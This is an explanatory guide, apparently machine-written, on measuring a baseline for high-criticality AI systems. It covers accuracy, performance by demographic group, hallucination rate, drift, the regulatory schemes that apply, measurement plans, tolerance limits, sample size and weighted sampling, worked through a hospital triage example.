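# Baseline measurement of high-criticality AI systems: accuracy, performance by demographic group, hallucination rate and stability over time

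## What a baseline is and which systems need one

A baseline is a documented first measurement of a deployed AI system's performance, used as the reference for every later measurement. Baselines matter most for high-criticality systems, those whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety, rights or livelihood. Examples are software that reads medical scans, ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or flags benefit claims as possible fraud.

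Operators tend to discover that they lack a baseline only when they need one. Suppose a benefits agency has used a fraud-flagging system for a year, and its caseworkers begin to complain that it flags too many honest people. The agency checks 1,000 recent claims and finds that the system flagged one in ten honest claimants. Without a baseline, the agency cannot tell whether the system has got worse. The rate may have been one in ten since the first day, or one in thirty until the supplier changed the underlying model in the spring. The agency can still work out the earlier rate if it kept the early claims and the system's outputs. Otherwise, that rate is probably lost, because the supplier may no longer run the old version.

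A usable baseline gives a score for one fixed configuration of the system: the model version, the prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), any documents the system looks up, and the software that serves it. It includes an estimate of the score's uncertainty, since a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. It also records how people chose the cases and graded the outputs, in enough detail for someone else to do the same a year later.

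Operators often mistake other evidence for a baseline, most commonly a public benchmark score. A benchmark tests a model on a shared set of questions, without the prompt, documents and people it works with in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a model inside a larger workflow encounters cases that benchmarks do not currently measure. They add that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and that the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next.

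An audit is closer to a baseline. An outside examiner judges the system once against a law or standard, and may measure a good deal. But if the examiner records only a pass, and not the cases and grading rules, a later team can't repeat the measurements. Incident reports cover only harm that somebody noticed and wrote down, so a tumour that scan-reading software missed may never appear in one. They also don't include a count of all the cases in which harm could have occurred. A rise from three reports last year to six this year could therefore mean that the system got worse, that it was used more, or that staff learned how to file reports.

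### Four properties to measure

The baseline of a high-criticality system should cover accuracy, performance by demographic group, hallucination rate and stability over time.

Accuracy is how well the system's outputs agree with the reference answers, the answers that graders treat as correct. Some cases have no reference answer, which is a separate problem. A single percentage doesn't show the direction of the errors, so evaluators count right and wrong outputs separately for each kind of case. The invented figures below describe 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of them fraudulent.

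| | System flagged the claim | System did not flag the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the system detects, here 40 of the 50 fraudulent claims, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged, here 855 of the 950 honest claims, or 90%. Overall accuracy is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% that a system would score if it never flagged anything. The public would probably be most concerned about the 95 honest people under suspicion, more than twice the number of fraudulent claims that the system caught.

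Another sample of 1,000 claims would give slightly different percentages. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Here the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 88% to 92%. The interval for sensitivity is much wider, from about 67% to 89%, because the sample contained only 50 fraudulent claims. If sensitivity were 72% in next year's sample, the agency would not have good evidence of a decline.

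Performance by demographic group means the same measurements taken within each demographic slice, which is the set of cases that belong to one group or to a combination of groups. An average can hide a wide gap between slices. Suppose 190 of the 950 honest claimants were born abroad and the system wrongly flagged 57 of them. Their rate of false suspicion would be 30% and the other honest claimants' rate would be 5% (38 out of 760), but the overall specificity would still be 90%.

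The hallucination rate applies to systems that write text, such as a tool that summarises a claimant's file for the caseworker. A hallucination is a statement that the system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source material. Hallucinations need to be measured separately because a summary can lead to the right decision and still mention a hospital visit that never took place.

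Of the four properties, only stability over time requires more than one measurement. The first measurement provides a starting point and two means of comparison. One is a live sample, which evaluators draw from the system's real use by a known random procedure. The other is a fixed test set, which contains cases with known answers that evaluators run again at each measurement. Together, they may help evaluators distinguish the possible causes of a change in results. Input drift is a change over time in the kinds of cases the system receives, as when a recession brings in thousands of first-time claimants. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same kind of case, as when a new law redefines income. A system change is a change in the model, prompt, retrieved documents or serving software that alters the output for the same input.

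Good results on all four would not make a system trustworthy. Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories, and the four properties fall almost entirely within the one they call functionality, which concerns whether the system continues to work as intended. Their other categories are:

- operations, meaning consistent service across the infrastructure
- human factors, including whether people can understand the system
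- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with regulations
- large-scale effects on human flourishing

A system with an excellent baseline might still leak personal data or fail every Monday morning, and caseworkers might still stop checking its suggestions.

### How a system comes to count as critical

Regulators have their own categories for these systems, and what an operator must measure depends on the category. The most elaborate is "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a system can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law covers and a third party must assess before sale. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) limit this route to AI that affects the product's safety. A system can also qualify if its use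 is listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The provider, roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, can take an Annex III system out of the category by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself, though authorities can ask for the documentation. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

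The Act's requirements for high-risk systems come fairly close to a baseline. *Article 9* requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", consistent performance throughout the system's life, and a declaration of the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life. None of these articles contains a number. *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the provider must propose a figure and defend it.

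The deployer, meaning the hospital, bank or agency that uses the system, has lighter duties. Article 26 requires it to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and to keep the logs for at least six months. The article does not separately require the deployer to measure accuracy on its own cases. A deployer that does not measure accuracy at the start could reconstruct a baseline from its logs, but after six months the logs may no longer exist.

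The duties in Articles 9, 15 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date stays outside the Act's high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly, so a record of the original configuration, which a baseline needs anyway, may also help to determine whether the law applies. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The same amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans. It also permits the use of sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, when this is necessary to detect bias in a high-risk system. Deployers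 may also use such data for this purpose, but the provision does not require them to look for bias.

In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget office as memorandum M-25-21, directs federal agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. An agency must also have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that does not perform "at an appropriate level", and the agency decides what that level is. The memo governs the agencies' own use of AI, so it does not apply to private hospitals or employers, and it exempts AI within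 national security systems.

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced SR 11-7, the guidance from 2011. Under the new guidance, a bank ranks each model by materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output, for instance by portfolio size) with purpose (what the bank uses the model for). Material models warrant closer oversight. The guidance describes two kinds of measurement that would suit a baseline well: outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, and continued monitoring as products, clients and markets change.

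But the bank chooses the thresholds and the frequency, and the guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence), so it does not cover a chatbot that explains loan refusals to customers. The bank has to determine the controls for such a chatbot through its own governance.

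A deeper difference from the European scheme is that the Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and materiality depends mostly on what is at stake for the bank. A scoring model for a small loan product could rank as immaterial even if it decides whether a family gets credit. Under Annex III the same model would normally be high-risk, however small the portfolio.

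Medical device law is older than the other schemes and sets stricter requirements for riskier devices. The US Food and Drug Administration places devices in class I, II or III, from lowest to highest risk. Most class I devices need no review before sale. The manufacturer of a class II device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and to meet any special controls for its type, which can include performance testing. Class III devices need the most extensive evidence of safety and effectiveness.

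The EU's 2017 medical device regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally class IIa, or higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A third party must assess devices in class IIa and above, and this requirement also brings medical AI into the AI Act's high-risk category. In both jurisdictions, the manufacturer is mainly responsible for the evidence before sale and, to a varying extent, after it. The classes themselves do not require a hospital to measure how the device performs on its own patients.

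The European Union has not settled which law will govern the accuracy of medical AI. Its amendment to the AI Act allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

### The European accuracy standard

All four schemes leave the provider or operator to set the acceptable level of performance and to choose most of the method. In the EU, technical standards should eventually supply some of the method. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas of the AI Act, including accuracy and robustness (how well a system holds up under errors, faults and changed conditions). Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a "harmonised" standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to conform, and an authority that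 disagrees has to prove that it does not.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) presents it as a framework for the provider's quality management, covering governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. The standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It can call for the provider to have a measurement process, but another standard covers measuring accuracy.

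Accuracy belongs to a series of drafts called prEN 18229, whose part numbers have changed, which can mislead readers. Part 2 used to be "Accuracy and robustness", and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still cites it under that title in its non-binding guide to robustness. DIN, the German standards institute, also lists Part 2 under the old title, although the abstract in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry is about transparency. Part 1 now covers logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. DIN's list of projects now has accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and neither entry shows a draft. Logging is well ahead, and the draft of Part 1 in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out to national members for comment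 in May.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the delayed standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). With less than four weeks of that quarter left, the standards on accuracy and robustness will almost certainly be late.

Part 4, when it is published, is also unlikely to set a minimum accuracy for operators to meet. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry lists Part 4's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations in any sector. A text that has to suit both exam marking and tumour detection can prescribe how to state and document accuracy, but hardly how much is enough. Portail Qualité lists more specialised drafts on bias, performance measurement for classification systems and the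 evaluation of language systems, all unfinished in July 2026.

The standards are late, and the underlying methods are also immature. NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, is the broadest recent account of this second problem. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started with 23 papers on monitoring deployed systems and expanded the set to 87 by following citations and practitioners' suggestions. It also held three workshops in 2025 with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 experts from industry and academia. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same themes.

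This evidence is qualitative, so it shows what practitioners find hard, but not how many operators have a baseline or how good those baselines are. Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methodologies and even a common terminology are still "nascent". They list detecting drift among the difficulties, and leave open how often to measure and how far to rely on automated checks instead of human ones. Operators therefore have no validated general procedure for setting a baseline or a tolerance limit (a value set in advance whose breach requires a stated action). They have to choose their own procedure and write down their reasons before the first results come in.

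## Writing the measurement plan

A measurement plan is a short, dated document in which the operator fixes the rules before anyone grades the system's outputs. This makes it harder to choose rules that suit the results. Without a plan, a team that learns that its tool catches 84% of urgent patients could find reasons to set the minimum at 80%.

In this invented example, a hospital group's emergency departments handle 40,000 visits a month. About 5% of the patients, or 2,000, are truly urgent. The group has bought an AI tool that reads the notes a triage nurse types when a patient arrives. The tool flags some patients for urgent review by a senior doctor, and it drafts a summary of about ten factual statements for every patient. Patients without a flag wait their turn unless a nurse steps in. Before the group had the tool, nurses chose which patients got urgent review.

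Two NIST drafts offer the group some help with its plan. The more general one is *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The operator builds its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure. The framework contains no standard set of tests. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists its four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. A measurement plan covers the first two. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the flexibility because organisations easily come to care more about completing an assessment than about learning from it. But an operator can also design a test that its system will pass, which is another reason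 to write the plan early and show it to someone outside the project.

The other draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, groups the practices into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. These practices would suit the hospital group's fixed test set better than its live sample. Comments closed on 31 March 2026 for AI 800-2 and on 6 October for TEVV-Athlon, and neither document appears to be final. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own best practices in July, but left out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results, which are the parts a hospital would find hardest.

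### From the decision to the population

The group begins with the decisions that the tool informs. The flag affects who sees a doctor first, and the summary affects what the doctor does in the first few minutes. A good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, recommends describing each use as a "critical user journey", which covers the user, the user's goal and the sequence of tasks. In one example, a clinician drafts a discharge summary with AI. The framework treats hallucinations, omissions and factual errors as the main risk there, since these can corrupt the record and misinform later decisions.

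The plan should then set out the harm each kind of error could cause and who would suffer it. An urgent patient whom the tool misses may deteriorate in the waiting room. A false flag takes several minutes of a doctor's time and makes another patient wait longer. A false statement in the summary, such as "no known allergies", could lead to a dangerous prescription, as could omitting a real allergy. Overall accuracy counts all these errors equally. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 AI models, makes a similar criticism of AI agent evaluations. A standard accuracy score cannot distinguish a mostly safe agent from one whose rare failures do irreversible damage.

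The plan therefore needs a metric for the error behind each harm. Sensitivity reflects missed patients, and specificity reflects false flags. For the summaries, the group measures the share of statements that are hallucinations and the share of summaries that omit an allergy, a current medicine or an abnormal vital sign.

Evaluators easily forget omissions, and a plan that counts only false statements will miss them. States United's *AI and Elections* examined how well AI products answer American voters' questions. In follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, the error rates of both AI models fell to zero, CyberScoop reports. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. The study's most important measure of usefulness to voters was whether the answers linked to a state election website, and they did so less than 40%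 of the time.

Percentages are easier to judge when converted into numbers of people. If the hospital tool had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, it would miss 200 urgent patients a month and raise 3,800 false flags, about twice as many as its correct flags. Even a hallucination rate of 2% per statement would put a hallucination in nearly one summary in five, if each summary had ten statements and errors occurred independently.

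The population is the set of cases that the metric describes. Defining it as "all emergency visits" leaves open whether to include children, patients whom ambulance crews take straight to a treatment room, and visits during which the tool was down. Excluding outages would measure the tool's sensitivity only when it works, but patients also arrive during outages. The group therefore includes every visit with a triage note, and counts an urgent patient as missed if the tool returned nothing.

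### Choosing the comparator

A sensitivity of 88% could be excellent or unacceptable, depending on what the hospital had before. The operator judges the system against a comparator, which is usually the previous process, unaided staff or a rival system.

The previous process is often the fairest comparison, because it is what patients would have had otherwise. But if the group compares the nurses' results from June with the tool's results from January, the difference could come from winter illnesses or new staff. The group also has to measure the previous process before it ends, or at least keep the notes and the nurses' decisions.

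A silent trial avoids the problem of timing. The tool runs but nobody sees its output, and unaided staff decide about the same patients. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues list such trials among the usual steps before a release. But a silent trial can't show how nurses behave once they see the flags. They may catch some of the tool's misses, or they may stop looking closely at patients without a flag. The comparison also gets harder to repeat, because nurses who have used the tool for two years may be out of practice at deciding without it.

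Comparing the system with a rival product helps the hospital choose which to buy, but it is a poor way to decide whether to use AI at all, because both products may do worse than the nurses.

Before the hospital group launched the tool, nurses decided unaided which patients to send for urgent review. The group grades a sample of their decisions from the month before launch, and does so before anyone grades the tool's. Suppose the nurses sent 90% of the urgent patients for urgent review, along with 10% of the others.

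### Three ways to set a tolerance limit

The simplest limit is an absolute standard, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%. Staff can understand it, and the hospital can write it into a contract. But it doesn't account for how well nurses do without the tool. If nurses find 95% of urgent patients, a tool that finds 91% would pass despite missing 80 more patients a month. If they find only 80%, the hospital would reject a tool that finds 88%, even though it would catch 160 more patients a month.

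An absolute standard also encourages people to optimize for the number. The vendor could reach any sensitivity by making the tool flag more patients, and a tool that flagged everyone would score 100%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to Marks, NIST applies the law to AI evaluation in the TEVV-Athlon draft and recommends several complementary methods. At the least, a plan that sets a minimum sensitivity should also set a minimum specificity.

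A non-inferiority limit allows the system to be worse than the comparator, but only by up to a stated margin. If the nurses' sensitivity is 90% and the margin is five percentage points, the tool's sensitivity has to be at least 85%. This ties the limit to a real alternative, but a tool that replaces a bad process can pass even if it is slightly worse. Losses can also accumulate across versions. If each version may be five points worse than the one before, three replacements could lower the group's sensitivity from 90% to 75% without breaching the limit.

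An evaluator may also find "no significant difference" between the tool and the nurses only because the sample had too few patients to detect one. The evaluator has to show that the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

The third approach is to assign a weight to each error and compare the expected totals. It is the only one of the three that weighs misses against false flags directly, but the weights are its weak point. Suppose a very selective tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and a false flag has a weight of one.

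| | Urgent patients missed per month | False flags per month | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 200 | 3,800 | 5,800 | 7,800 |
| Selective tool | 400 | 760 | 4,760 | 8,760 |

If a miss is given a weight of 10 units, the tool scores better than the nurses, although it misses twice as many urgent patients. At 20 units, the nurses score better. The ranking reverses at about 15, and a hospital would probably struggle to justify choosing 14 over 16. The totals also depend on how many patients are urgent, so a bad flu season could change the ranking with no change in the tool.

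The hospital group combines the approaches. It sets the sensitivity limit at 85%, five points below the nurses' 90%, and keeps that number fixed so that the margins can't add up across versions. It bases the specificity limit on the doctors' capacity to review about 6,400 flagged patients a month, which leaves room for roughly 4,600 false flags, or a specificity of 88%. A tool exactly at both limits would be worse than the nurses on both measures, however they are weighted. The limits therefore mark where the group must act, and are well below the performance it hopes for. Even so, a five-point drop in sensitivity means 100 more missed patients a month. The clinical director should be willing to defend that figure in public, for instance by showing that the summaries save enough of the doctors' time to justify the risk.

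### How many cases, and who grades them

The limit largely determines the sample size. The group requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%. With 400 urgent visits in the sample, the tool would have to detect about 88.5% of them to pass. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass roughly six times in seven, while one with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass only about 3% of the time.

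Since one visit in twenty is urgent, a simple random sample needs about 8,000 visits to contain 400 urgent ones. At three minutes each, grading them would take 400 hours. The group can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from the visits most likely to be urgent. Checking the summaries requires fewer visits, because 300 summaries contain about 3,000 statements. These statements provide somewhat less information than 3,000 separate cases would, since errors tend to cluster in the same summaries.

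These figures assume that the nurses' 90% is exact, although it also came from a sample. Allowing for uncertainty on both sides would require about 650 urgent visits from each to give the same chance of passing. With a margin of three points, it would require about 1,800 from each, nearly every urgent patient in a month. Hospitals that want a tight margin may not be able to collect enough visits to verify it.

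The last choice is who does the measuring. The vendor knows the tool best and may already have the equipment to test it, but it profits from a good result. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinical and development teams to set passing thresholds together, according to the clinical risk of each application. Basing thresholds on clinical risk seems right, but a developer benefits from lenient ones, so the hospital's clinicians should have the final say.

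NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, distinguishes between checking a developer's claims and testing a system against independent criteria. Checking a claim tends to give a yes-or-no answer, and US consumer protection law often provides a remedy if the claim is false. However, a vendor's claim of 95% sensitivity could be true of the hospitals where the vendor tested and still be a poor guide to the system's sensitivity for this group's patients. A baseline therefore needs independent criteria, though the group can use the same data to check the vendor's claim.

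Full independence is expensive, and the hospital isn't neutral either, because somebody there chose the tool. A workable minimum is to withhold the sampled cases from the vendor, hide the tool's flag from the doctors who decide whether a patient was urgent, and have someone who played no part in the purchase sign the results.

### Measuring the deployed system

The model is only one component of the system that patients encounter. If the hospital's software cuts off notes after 2,000 characters and some nurses mention chest pain near the end, the model could miss those patients even if it did very well on full notes in the vendor's laboratory. The flag might also appear on a screen that busy staff rarely open. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than the model in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a NIST pilot, using field tests, annotated dialogues and questionnaires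 for the testers.

Choosing what to test is harder when a product changes with the user. States United tested a free ChatGPT subscription, Google's AI in an incognito session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of election-sceptical browsing. An evaluator could instead send the questions through a developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into their own software. This makes it easier to repeat thousands of questions under the same settings, but the interface may lack the public product's safeguards, instructions or web search. A baseline should use the route that real users take, and many organisations build their services on the developer interface. The two routes may give similar answers anyway, which the evaluator can check by putting a random subset of the questions through both.

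The system includes the people who work with the tool. Princeton University's researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but inadequate to work alone. The hospital tool does some of each. A doctor reviews every flagged patient and corrects false flags within minutes, but nobody routinely reviews the patients without a flag, so for them the tool works almost unsupervised. The group therefore scores the flag alone and, separately, the final decision after the nurses have intervened.

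The group records the following items and keeps them unchanged while it collects the sample:

- the exact model version, since a general product name may refer to a different model next month
- the full prompt, including any instructions that the vendor adds
- the retrieval sources, such as treatment guidelines or patient records, with the date of each copy
- the settings, including the score above which the tool flags a patient, any limit on the length of notes, and the degree of randomness in the output
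- the user interface, with screenshots of what nurses and doctors see and in what order
- the human review step: who reviews, how quickly, with what training, and with what power to overrule the tool

Some vendors won't freeze a model for a customer, in which case the group should at least use the contract to require notice of model changes, save every output with its date, and run the fixed test set at the start and end of the sampling period. Single runs are also unreliable because outputs vary randomly. Princeton researchers ran each task five times because two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. The group should do the same with its fixed test set.

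### The plan on one page

| Item | The hospital group's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which patients a senior doctor reviews urgently, and what the doctor does first |
| Harm | A missed patient deteriorates; a false flag delays other patients; a false or missing fact misleads the doctor |
| Metrics | Sensitivity and specificity of the flag; share of summary statements that are hallucinations; share of summaries that omit an allergy, a current medicine or an abnormal vital sign |
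| Population | Every emergency visit with a triage note in the first full month of use, at all sites and hours, including outages; results overall and by demographic group |
| Comparator | Triage nurses without the tool in the month before launch: sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% |
| Tolerance limits | Lower end of the 95% interval: sensitivity at least 85%, specificity at least 88%. Upper end: hallucinated statements at most 1%, summaries with a critical omission at most 3% |
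| Sample size | 400 urgent visits (about 8,000 visits in a simple random sample); 300 summaries, or about 3,000 statements |
| Who measures | The group's clinical audit team, with doctors from outside the emergency departments as graders; the vendor has no access to the sampled cases |
| Configuration | The six recorded items, unchanged during the month of sampling |

The medical director signs and dates the page before anyone starts grading the tool, and names the person who must act if the tool breaches a limit. Some choices in the plan will probably turn out to be wrong. The graders may find, for example, that hundreds of notes are too short to judge. The group can still change the plan, but it should date the amendment, give the reason, and report the results under both the old and new rules.

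## Drawing inputs that represent real use

The hospital group wants results that hold for all 40,000 emergency visits in a month, but its doctors can grade only a few thousand. It therefore needs a complete list of the visits and a sound way to sample visits from it. The tool's own log is the easiest list to obtain, but it is a poor choice.

### The sampling frame

A sampling frame is the list from which evaluators draw cases. A case missing from the frame cannot be selected, however large the sample. The tool's log contains only the notes that reached the tool, so a sample from it cannot include urgent patients whose notes failed to reach the tool during an outage.

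Logs can also list the same case twice. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested a system from the software company Canvas Medical that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. In their experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note hit at least one error, although automatic retries raised the completion rate to 99.6%. Sampling from all attempts could therefore count some consultations more than once, while sampling only from completed notes would leave out the failures that retries did not fix.

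A frame can easily lose:

- requests that failed or timed out
- users who gave up, such as a nurse who closed a slow screen before the result appeared
- new sites, if someone wrote the export before they joined
- notes in other languages, if a filter discards text that it can't process
- cases that staff never sent to the system, because the answer seemed obvious or they didn't trust the tool

The lost cases may be quite unlike the rest. For example, nurses might skip the tool on the busiest nights, when a missed patient would also wait longest. Some use never reaches an official log. Rao and colleagues note that employees may ask AI services work questions through their personal accounts.

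The best remedy is to build the sampling frame from a record that exists whether or not the AI worked. The hospital group matches every visit in its patient registration system to the tool's log. If the registration system contains 40,000 visits with a triage note and the log contains 39,100, the other 900 stay in the frame as unflagged visits, and the group finds out what happened to them. It also removes duplicates and the fake patients that staff create for training. A bank could do the same with its loan applications. The operator of a public chatbot has no independent list of people who wanted help, so it can only count the sessions that ended without an answer and state who is missing.

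### Choosing cases from the frame

Evaluators should draw a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection above zero. In deployed systems, cases often reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect of this kind of selection on a dataset of conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed them as if they were random. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. Grading more complaints therefore mostly narrows the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

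The simplest probability sample gives every visit the same chance of being selected. It needs no weights, and an outsider can easily check it. But if the hospital group drew 2,000 visits this way, only about 100 of the patients would be urgent, and the sample might by chance include very few visits from a small site.

Stratified sampling solves the second problem. The evaluator divides the frame into groups (strata) and draws a random sample from each, for instance 200 visits from every site. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, a 2026 method for testing AI products, has evaluators work with a domain expert to choose strata based on characteristics that may influence the model's behaviour. Stratification can also make the overall estimate more precise if cases within a stratum tend to get similar results. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling,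 and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) tested this on image classifiers, with strata based on predictions of where the model would be right. For the same number of graded images, stratification didn't improve precision on one dataset and improved it about tenfold on another. An operator can't count on a large gain, but sensible strata rarely make the estimate less precise.

In cluster sampling, the evaluator draws whole groups, such as 40 nursing shifts, and grades the visits in each. This saves work when graders have to travel or request records one ward at a time. But visits from the same shift tend to resemble one another, partly because the same nurses wrote the notes, so they provide less information than independent visits. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the number of visits divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of visits per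 cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 50 visits per shift and a *ρ* of only 0.02, 2,000 visits provide about as much information as 1,010 independent ones.

Whatever the design, the sample should cover the whole period, because night nurses may write shorter notes and Monday's patients may differ from Saturday's. To spread the sample over all hours and days, the group can sort the visits by arrival time and take every twentieth one from a random starting point. An interval that matches a cycle in the data would bias the sample. For example, taking one visit every 24 hours would always select the same shift. A sample drawn only from June can't represent January, even if it covers June evenly.

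Evaluators may also want to oversample rare, dangerous cases, which won't distort the results if they record each case's chance of selection. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three AI models read administrative texts about funding and voted on whether each concerned research. The researchers sorted the texts into six strata by voting pattern and sampled within them, but included all of the 71 largest research grants and commitments. The hospital group could likewise check every unflagged patient who died within a day and sample the others. Graders can also treat complaints as a separate stratum and check all of them.

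A set of hard cases can reveal weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate how often a system fails in real use if each case's chance of being selected is unknown. In *ClinEdge* (2026), medical professionals chose real cases with a feature that they expected to mislead AI models. The best of seven systems passed 8 of the 32 cases, and all seven failed the same 11. Because of how the cases were chosen, the best system's 75% failure rate is not an estimate of how often it would be wrong about ordinary patients.

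### Weighting the results

In its first full month, the hospital tool flags 3,200 visits and leaves 36,800 unflagged. Reviewers check 500 flagged visits and 1,500 unflagged ones. They check a much larger share of the flagged visits because they also want to know how often a flag is right. The sampling weight, the number of real cases that one sampled case stands for, is the number of visits in the stratum (flagged or unflagged) divided by the number checked in that stratum.

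| | Visits in the month | Visits checked | Urgent visits found | Sampling weight | Estimated urgent visits in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,200 | 500 | 275 | 6.4 | 1,760 |
| Unflagged | 36,800 | 1,500 | 10 | about 24.5 | about 245 |
| Total | 40,000 | 2,000 | 285 | | about 2,005 |

The weighted sensitivity is 1,760/2,005, or about 87.8%. Without the weights, it would be 275/285, or 96.5%, which is too high because each of the ten missed patients represents about four times as many people as each detected one. A reviewer who used the unweighted figure would estimate that the tool misses about 70 urgent patients a month, when the better estimate is about 245.

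The weights lower sensitivity but raise specificity. Of the 1,715 visits in the sample that were not urgent, the tool correctly left 1,490 unflagged, or 86.9%, which is below the group's 88% minimum. The weighted figure is 96.2%. Without weights, the group could have wrongly concluded that the tool was good at finding urgent patients but raised too many false alarms.

For any design with known selection chances, the formula is

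$$\text{estimated sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_i w_i u_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i u_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

The sums run over the sampled visits, where $\pi_i$ is the chance that visit $i$ was sampled, $u_i$ is 1 if the patient was urgent and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ is 1 if the tool raised a flag and 0 otherwise. The numerator estimates how many urgent patients were flagged in the month, and the denominator estimates how many urgent patients there were. Each is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate, a weighted total that is correct on average over repeated samples. Other rates can be estimated the same way. Weights can't correct for a sampling frame that leaves cases out, because a case with no chance of selection would need a weight of one divided by zero.

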